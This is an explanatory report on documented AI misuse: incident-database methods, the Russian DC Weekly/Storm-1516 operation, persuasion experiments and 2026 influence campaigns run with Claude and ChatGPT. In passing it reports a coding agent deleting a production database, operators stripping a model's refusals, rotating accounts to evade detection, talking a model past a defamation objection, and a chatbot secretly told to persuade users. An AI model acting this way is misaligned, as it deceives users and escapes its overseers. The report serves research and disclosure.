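# AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfakes: the documented harms and how they are classified

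## What counts as a documented harm, and who keeps the records

AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfakes are harms that people do to others using generative AI, software that produces text, computer code, pictures, sound or video on request. Propagandists ran fake newspapers, hackers stole passwords and people pasted faces onto pornographic photographs long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Since then, generative AI tools have become cheap and easy to use, and press reports, company disclosures and academic studies of their abuse have accumulated. How much we can conclude from those records depends a good deal on who compiled them and how.

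### The technology and the vocabulary

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text, including computer code, on request. Propagandists use it because it can fluently write an article or a hundred comments in whatever language and tone they want. An image generator learns patterns from pictures and makes new ones from a written description or a photograph that the user supplies. Sexual deepfakes depend on the photograph to show a particular person. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command without a person typing each step. Intruders want agents because breaking into a network takes a long chain of small technical tasks.

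Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do something that may harm others. A swindler who clones a stranger's voice misuses the cloning tool even if the tool works as its makers intended. An error by the system itself is not misuse. For example, a Cursor coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS while working on another task. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists this case among software failures, since nobody intended the deletion.

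The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, classifies an event as an incident if harm linked to an AI system occurred, and as a hazard if harm was only possible. The distinction appears in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026 Iranian state media released an AI-made video of drones attacking the headquarters of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* filed it as a hazard because no attack had followed.

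Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is false content spread without that intent. The same picture can be both, depending on why someone shares it. During the war in Iran, images reportedly made with Google's Gemini purported to show captured American special forces soldiers. Whoever made them to fool people was spreading disinformation, and a user who believed them and passed them on was spreading misinformation. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it. Atherton gives a Bulgarian example from February 2026, in which a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles with apparently AI-generated pictures boosted one party's posts before an election.

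A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A deepfake of Elton John reportedly led a man in Ohio to authorise $20,000 in charges. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covers sexual or intimate images of a real person made or shared without their consent. It includes private photographs posted by a former partner and synthetic nudes of the kind an extortionist reportedly used against a man in Wichita, Kansas. Nudification is the use of AI to alter a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear naked or nearly naked. A former teacher in New Orleans allegedly did this with girls' pictures from social media.

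Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims a large uplift for a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to run a campaign against several victims. The company judges that such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

### Records built from the press

The AI Incident Database is an archive of news articles, court filings and similar documents to which anyone may submit a source. Its editors decide what counts as an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell them to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, an actual or narrowly avoided harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. A deceptive picture shown only in a laboratory demonstration counts as an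 "issue", the database's word for a hazard, and so does a general warning that somebody could use AI for propaganda. A fake video of a candidate that circulated and prompted an official complaint counts as an incident. So does a fraudulent transfer that a bank employee stopped at the last moment, although it would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The editors record allegations without ruling on them, which is why many of their titles contain "reportedly" or "purportedly".

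Software selects the entries in the OECD's monitor. According to the OECD's 2025 description, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. One of OpenAI's smaller language models removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the label that most of its articles received. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, the monitor keeps between ten and thirty (the OECD gives both figures). The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

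These different entry rules lead to different totals. The monitor held about 19,400 entries by late November 2026, while the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 at the end of July. Forecasts and warnings account for some of the gap. Within two days in November, the monitor recorded a bank's projection of job losses and a speech by the Pope about military AI as hazards. The OECD's subtitle for it, "automated media discourse monitor", is a fair description.

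Both collections miss harms that journalists did not report, and press coverage is selective. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that this way of collecting incidents captures sudden, legally visible events better than harms that build up slowly. None of those records includes a child's own account; every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. This is a serious gap for harms such as nudification, where many victims are schoolgirls.

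Where editors search also affects which incidents get recorded. Atherton classified 22 of the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026 as synthetic-media scams, 16 as political misinformation and influence operations, 11 as sexual abuse and harassment, and five as cybersecurity and related misuse. Atherton had spent part of those months searching newspapers and fact-checking services in the Balkans, so the batch includes scam videos from Croatia and Bulgaria, some of them two or three years old. Their addition reflects that search and is not evidence of a new wave of fraud in Croatia in early 2026.

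### Why the counts mislead

A rising count of AI incidents does not establish that AI is becoming more dangerous, although such counts are quoted as evidence that it is. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. If use doubles while harm per use falls by a third, and the same share of harms is recorded, the count rises by a third even though each use has become safer. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical survey, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It presents the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety, which may be true but cannot be established from these totals.

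Changes in media coverage can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. TIME attributed some of the growth in the AI Incident Database to heavier media coverage, while by the OECD's count, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes, including synthetic media and cyberattacks, by their share of press attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that coverage biases the counts downward much more than upward, because any single mishap is less likely to make the news as AI becomes routine.

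A single entry can also cover many victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two harmful conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries were composite accounts covering many users. They treat database totals as a minimum, reasoning that the true number cannot be lower than the recorded one, but this holds only to the extent that the recorded allegations are true.

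Compulsory reporting would help, but little of it exists. The European Union's AI Act requires certain providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to consolidate or publish the reports. California's law applies to only a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, so it doesn't cover a doctored nude of a classmate. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports.

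### Threat reports

A company that runs its models on its own servers has records of what the user asked for, what the model produced and which account was involved. Journalists rarely get this material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system details and information about tools as key items missing from the public databases. When the company's investigators find an account breaking the rules, they close it, and the company occasionally publishes some of the cases in a threat report. Security firms also publish threat reports.

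Reports by AI companies can include details that no press archive could provide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, rebuilt whatever had been flagged, and repeated the process until nothing was. But Anthropic alone chose the cases, and it says they are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical ones. Such a report shows what the most inventive abusers managed to do, but gives almost no idea of how many ordinary ones there were. Outsiders also cannot check the company's interpretation against the logs.

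The AI company can also see only what happens on its own service. Its staff can watch an operator prepare a campaign, including the drafts, translations and invented personas, but once the operator publishes, they have to search social media like everybody else to learn whether anyone read it. Intrusions raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic reports that the attackers of one energy company claimed they could control car chargers in customers' homes, but it does not confirm the claim. The AI company cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machine.

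AI companies' threat reports understate the amount of misuse and give too much weight to sophisticated cases. A company may want to publicize a dramatic case because it shows that the model is powerful and the staff are vigilant, but it may also withhold an embarrassing one. Totals of banned accounts are also an unreliable measure of trends in misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that they reflect investment in detection, so a company that hires more investigators will ban more accounts even if its users' behavior hasn't changed.

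### Measurements by outside researchers

Academics, survey firms and independent institutes can choose a question first and then collect data to answer it. Because they decide whom to ask or what to sample, theirs is the only one of the three records that can, in principle, show how common something is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a prevalence estimate from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. The estimate depends on what respondents know and are willing to disclose, so it would miss a woman who doesn't know that a colleague has made such an image of her.

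Experiments can isolate an effect, but under less realistic conditions. In one study with 8,221 participants, summarised in the same report, propaganda written by a language model raised readers' agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by people. But the participants were given the text, whereas a real propagandist has to reach readers, which often costs more than writing the text. Laboratory figures therefore tend to overstate the effect of a real campaign. Surveys of victims probably tend to miss some of what has happened to them.

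### The state of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an expert consensus on these harms. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms from scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited, partly because embarrassment and fear of further harm keep victims from reporting. They find that people use AI for manipulation, but see limited evidence that the practice is widespread or works better than human writing. They see strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, but leave open whether it has made attacks more numerous or more severe. The report covers only evidence published before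 December 2025.

### Four questions for any case

The evidence for a case can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so it helps to consider four questions separately: whether the event happened, whether it was done with AI, whether anyone was harmed, and whether the same thing would have happened without AI.

Company logs are usually the best evidence that an incident took place, and a single news story is usually the weakest. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a detection tool's output may not be enough to call a video AI-generated. Even when AI was certainly used, how much of the work it did varies widely. In the Bulgarian network, AI apparently supplied the profile pictures, while the Russian group's AI agents rebuilt malware by themselves.

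The evidence needed to show harm depends on the kind of harm. A sexual deepfake injures the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake, so proof that it exists and circulated is most of the evidence needed. Investigators can often measure the loss from a stolen database. Disinformation has to change what somebody believes or does to cause harm, and records often assume that it did. *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, includes machine-written reasoning that describes the damage to voters' trust as "realized and ongoing" without citing any measurement of trust.

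The last question is the hardest, and much of the evidence that seems to answer it does not. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether a harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. A cloned-voice swindle easily passes this test because it would have been a different swindle without the clone, even though the victim might have lost the same money to a good mimic. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% yearly rise in attacks by AI-using adversaries, a figure that *The Watchtower Imperative* sets beside the incident totals. That figure would have risen in the same way if existing gangs had added a chatbot to their tools and otherwise carried on as before. Measuring uplift requires comparing people working with AI to people working without it, or comparing the same operation before and after it adopted the technology.

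## A Russian-linked news site before and after it adopted a language model

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured how a language model affected a propaganda campaign that was already running on DC Weekly, a fake American news site. The researchers knew when the site adopted the model and had a full record of what it published. Outsiders seldom have this information about an influence operation, so they can rarely compare one before and after it adopts AI.

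In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that DC Weekly belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operators had taken an off-the-shelf news template, invented the journalists and filled the pages with stories from other outlets. Among these they planted more than a dozen fabrications, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues think the stolen news was mainly there to make the site look genuine. The operators used the language model on those stolen stories, so the study mostly measures them.

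### Dating the switch

Wack and colleagues traced every story DC Weekly published before 20 September 2023 to a few sources, chiefly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The operators had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. From 20 September the wording was new, and searches for phrases from the articles found no matches. The stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles published elsewhere on the same day, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media.

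One article from the first day included the sentence "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model." Later articles contained other text that the operators had failed to delete. Some of it showed that they had told the model to take a cynical tone about NATO and the US government, or to favour Donald Trump and the Republicans. Other articles contained scores from the model, such as 75 for the importance of a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority. These scores suggest that the operators used the model to choose stories as well as to rewrite them.

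The researchers downloaded the site's archive after identifying the operation but before anyone exposed it publicly, so the operators had no reason yet to delete posts or change their methods. Gaps in the automatic numbering of posts suggest that only a few are missing. The analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

### More articles, from more sources

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues compared against those busier months because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and using the slump as the baseline would have made the increase look larger.

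They also report that the range of topics widened, though the evidence for this is less direct. The researchers used a statistical topic model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share belonging to topic i. Entropy is zero when an article covers only one topic and highest when it is spread evenly over all of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%, and it rose for every number of topics they tried between 4 and 48. But this average measures how much individual articles mix topics, so a site that covered 28 topics, one per article, would score zero.

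The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range. When the operators could only copy stories, they needed outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With a language model, they could rewrite a neutral story, or one in Russian, in English with the slant added.

A second test compared articles from June and October 2023, using a model that scores how well a label fits an article on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for international news also rose, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October explains some of these changes, but guns and crime were still more common in October after the researchers controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine. Wack and colleagues can't tell whether the operators wanted more crime stories or whether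 the increase was a side effect of the new method.

### Whether the articles became less convincing

To test whether the extra volume had lowered quality, the researchers drew ten articles at random from each period, all about the invasion of Ukraine so that the change of topics would not distort the result. They showed the articles to a sample of 892 American adults balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, then excluded eight who finished in under ninety seconds and four who failed an attention check, leaving 880. Each person saw material from only one period and rated from one to five how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible its website seemed.

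Reading articles from either period raised agreement substantially compared with not reading them. The older, copied articles raised it slightly more, but chance could explain the difference. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), and respondents were no less willing to share the AI-written articles. The agreement question largely repeats one from the 8,221-person experiment on covert propaganda described earlier. That experiment used six articles from several Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Wack and colleagues compared articles within a single campaign.

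The survey compared the AI rewrites with human-written articles from RT and The Gateway Pundit, both professional partisan outlets. This was a fairly demanding standard for a 2023 model, and the rewrites roughly met it. The survey provides little evidence of how the model would have compared with the operators' own writing.

### How far the comparison goes

The evidence that AI raised output is good but not conclusive. The increase followed the switch closely, and the leaked scores and instructions show that the model did work that people would otherwise have had to do. But the study covered only one site and had no similar site without AI for comparison. The operators might have hired people or received more money in the same weeks, and the slump just beforehand suggests that they were reorganising something. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes.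 They also had no information on costs.

The study can establish much less about harm, because nobody observed the site's real readers. The survey participants read the articles because researchers had asked them to. Visitors to DC Weekly may have only glanced at a headline or already been convinced, and there may have been few of them. The study does document uplift in the production of camouflage. With the language model, the site produced more of it and drew on more sources, and readers could no longer detect it by pasting a sentence into a search engine.

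### The network moves to its own machines

Within months of being exposed, the operators used the same method to build sites that posed as news outlets from other American cities. The security company Recorded Future (2024) identified DC Weekly's reported owner as John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. Dougan said he owned the newer sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation. Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop, and other researchers call it Storm-1516.

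Evidence against that denial has since grown. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Belton, 2024) describes Russian documents, obtained by a European intelligence service, that record an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, funding Dougan. In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's computers. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed the work. An associate whom earlier press reports place in a GRU unit sent Dougan proof of payments for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023.

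Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that the hacked material also includes a simulation of a program that Dougan wrote to spread disinformation articles in bulk with AI. An anonymous source supplied the data and said they were incomplete. Journalists at CORRECTIV, the German newsroom that published both articles, checked samples and compared them with other records where they could. One person also confirmed to them having sent Dougan an email that appears in the leak. These checks are reasonably good evidence for the leak as a whole, but they don't authenticate every file.

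By 2025 the network had grown far beyond DC Weekly. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites that year, including 94 aimed at Germany's federal election and at least 141 posing as French media outlets. Some of the new sites published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before.

The same report concludes that the operators had probably stopped relying on Western AI services and were running models themselves. A French television interview with Dougan showed code that calls Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Investigators also found a login page for a chat interface for such models on a web address tied to Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained of Western bias in AI models and said he had asked the state news agency TASS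 for articles to retrain them with. He also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. The US Treasury and The Washington Post have linked GRU money to the servers.

It is much less certain which model the operators used. Text left in one article gives the model's knowledge cut-off as January 2023. Recorded Future loosely matched this to a small Llama model with a March 2023 cut-off, then named the two most popular versions that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests. Models' statements about their own cut-off dates are often wrong, and a version's popularity is weak evidence that these operators installed it.

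The move matters because OpenAI can refuse requests or close suspicious accounts only on its own service. People running a copy of Llama on a server in Moscow can strip out its refusals. A network that leaves a company's service also drops out of that company's threat reports, and readers could mistake its absence for a sign that the company had stopped it.

However, removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the operators seem to have had trouble getting usable output from their altered model. One published article consisted partly of an error message from the model saying that the text it had received was unclear. Such slips help investigators find the sites, but they have not stopped the network. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a campaign to undermine confidence in those countries' defences, and Hock reports attempts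 to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026.

### What controlled experiments find

Since the small survey on DC Weekly, researchers have run much larger persuasion experiments, most of them on conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to win them over to one of 707 political positions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

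Conversation with a model was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another. The written message therefore had an effect of about seven points, which is the more relevant figure for a fake news site. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have feared most, added less than one point.

The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate claims. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. But a model that the researchers told to fabricate evidence was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. Persuasiveness seems to depend on the number of claims, whether true or false.

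An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the size that Storm-1516 reportedly runs, initially moved opinion by about six points. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, the effect rose to about nine points, level with a version of GPT-4o. They infer that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems outside any company's control. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service on more than 56,000 conversations. A propagandist working entirely offline would have to find a substitute for both.

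Newer models also persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. AI beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. The advantage appears to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

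AI persuasion also affects what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI raised more real money for Save the Children than the canvassers did, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior such as signing petitions. But among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was too small to detect.

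### Getting anyone to listen

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation, so they didn't have to attract an audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them. An article that moves its readers by seven points but reaches one voter in a thousand moves the electorate by less than a hundredth of a point.

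In two experiments with 10,417 participants, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But chatbot persuasion is harder to scale, because a campaign can easily buy another million ad views and has no comparable way to buy that many political conversations.

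Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

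Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert effect corresponds to about one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation to 21 points. There were few opportunities for covert persuasion, even though the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, so the team added economic news and suggested questions to the home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

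Missed exposure is only part of the explanation. If the whole effect fell on the 60% who encountered the topic, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets exposes people to much less persuasion than a sustained argument does. The comparison also somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it had time to fade.

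Storm-1516 has a harder task than this chatbot did, because nobody is paying people to visit its websites. Recorded Future found that only six of 35 American-themed sites its operators registered in January 2025 had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news. When the network reaches a large audience, it is usually because influencers share a particular fabrication. Language models have made it cheaper to fill the websites, but there is little evidence that they have attracted readers.

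Some of the damage, however, may not show up in average opinion. The yacht story circulated while Congress was debating aid to Ukraine, and some of the people repeating it were members of Congress. A fabrication that reaches a few legislators could have consequences that an experiment on thousands of ordinary participants would not detect.

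## Covert influence campaigns exposed by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI exposed well over a dozen influence operations in 2026. Like the people behind DC Weekly, most of the operators could produce almost any amount of text, but few real people read it. A handful of campaigns got into news outlets or onto the radio, and one drew a public response from a politician. Both companies use the Breakout Scale to rate how far a campaign spread, so their cases can be compared.

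### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 while working at Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. Researchers who expose an operation seldom know what its operators wanted to achieve, so they can't easily say whether it succeeded. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo therefore assesses operations only by where their content appeared and who repeated it, both of which outsiders can observe.

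| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It has stayed in one community on one platform |
| Two | It has spread in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform |
| Three | It has spread across several platforms and reached several communities |
| Four | Mainstream media have amplified it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people have amplified it |
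| Six | It has led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Fake accounts that praise each other's posts on X are in Category One. If they copy those posts to Facebook for the same circle of followers, they move to Category Two. They reach Category Three only if the posts also spread to other communities. From Category Four upwards, the rating depends on who passes the content on. Category Six mixes different kinds of criteria, because a call for violence puts an operation there even if hardly anyone reads it.

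The lower categories give little indication of how many people read an operation's posts. In testimony to Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca), Nimmo described a Russian operation that posted hundreds of items on hundreds of platforms between 2014 and 2019, apparently without any real person seeing them. The scale also doesn't require measuring whether the targets changed their behavior, which Brookings, the think tank that published it, presents as an advantage. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, notes that people in the field still disagree about whether "impact" should mean reach, real-world outcomes or changed attitudes.

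### Four campaigns built with Claude

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts promoted the articles. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalism. Sometimes it turned one story into opposing partisan versions for different audiences, or added political content to nonpolitical stories. The agency told Claude to use a fixed format with three or four internal links per article, to push the sites up search rankings.

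Anthropic could not identify LKM's clients but suspects that one or more had a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda. In September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. The network published 318 articles about the DRC, typically supporting its government, but these were less than 4% of the total and so are weak evidence of a client. Most of the fake personas following the X accounts in the first weeks were tied to the DRC, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic found no sign that a government directed the work. It also found little engagement from real readers, and rated the campaign Two.

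In the second campaign, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The platform was used mainly in Malaysia and controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Claude helped build the software, including a system for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and routines that made new accounts look established before they started campaigning. Claude also rewrote articles from Russian and Chinese state media without naming their source, and drafted dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. After Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued.

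Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account but did not name a paying customer. The Turkish company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic also rated this campaign Two because it found no spread into genuine communities.

One person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, automated almost the whole process. The operator used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude at a time, and ran it often enough to collect at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other software turned the text into Bengali audio and video and queued the results for YouTube. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

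The stories promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator wanted the stories to be simple enough that "even village people understand". Anthropic rated the campaign Three and found no proof that the party paid for or directed it.

The campaign in the Central African Republic had a state sponsor. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, produced daily material for the FM station Radio Lengo Songo. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner mercenary group created and funded the station. Anthropic links the operator to Wagner's influence branch, which it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. The operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts that read like a local journalist's work.

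Claude also did much of the station's personnel work. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, wrote criteria for scoring the staff's articles, and recommended which employees to dismiss. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Telegram channels and local news outlets carried the station's content. Anthropic rated the campaign Four, the highest rating it gave in the September report.

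### Checking the ratings

Anthropic rated the Bengali campaign Category Three, but the campaign better fits Nimmo's definition of Category Two. Category Three requires several platforms and several communities. Anthropic based its rating on matching videos it found on various Bangladesh-focused channels on several platforms, which meets only the first requirement. It found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience, and the operator was targeting a single community, the Awami League's rural supporters. When OpenAI rated an earlier Iranian operation, it defined Category Two as activity on multiple platforms without evidence that real people picked up the content or shared it widely. A Category Three rating would be defensible if independent channels with their own followers had spread the Bengali videos, but Anthropic could not trace the full output to particular channels.

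Anthropic also treats broadcasting inconsistently. It gave a Two to a campaign by the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, because the television, satellite radio and shortwave radio outlets that carried it were the group's own. But Wagner created Lengo Songo, and an operation hasn't broken out merely because its sponsor's station broadcasts it. The stronger argument for a Four is that other local outlets carried the material. The operators also got it aired on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

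A one-category difference between two campaigns is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to check whether anyone outside each operation chose to share its content.

### Identical origins, very different audiences

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in 2024. Nimmo, by then principal investigator on its intelligence team, said at the time that operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024). A later OpenAI case gives unusually direct evidence of what helps them solve that problem.

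OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. They used ChatGPT to write posts for Rybar's own accounts and for accounts with no declared connection to it. A single prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views. The least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, received 57.

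The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Audience size explains most of the difference, but the remaining factor of three to four could come from the wording, the timing or X's recommendations. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. The evidence that followers matter is good, though it comes from only six tweets. AI wrote all six, so they don't show how well a human-written tweet would have done on the same accounts.

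OpenAI placed the operation at the top of Category Three because it spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet amplified it. Anthropic found that reach varied similarly among people who used Claude to prepare copy for Russian state media. One Telegram post matching their copy had about 2,000 views, while other text was broadcast. Across Anthropic's nine cases, content had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it.

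### Borrowing an outlet's readers

Two other campaigns in OpenAI's February report had more success publishing in outlets run by others than on social media. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most of its posts received fewer than ten reactions. However, regional Argentine news outlets apparently published some of its articles.

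The other campaign, probably run from Russia, placed commentary on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. It rated both campaigns at the low end of Category Four, but would have rated them lower based on their social media posts alone.

An Iranian operation used the same method on a larger scale. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that its operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to help pitch and polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They published almost 100 of these articles. Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران* reports that they appeared in 12 online outlets. The operation's social media comments cast Iran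 as a victim, accused the United States of aggression and warned that Israel was an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since removed their author pages. At Daily Kos, a progressive American site, one persona posted in a community section that anyone can join and where staff do not review posts beforehand. Because the total of almost 100 includes such posts, it overstates how often the operators fooled an editor. NPR reports no Breakout rating for the campaign, but the Middle East Monitor articles would justify a Four if the site counts as mainstream media.

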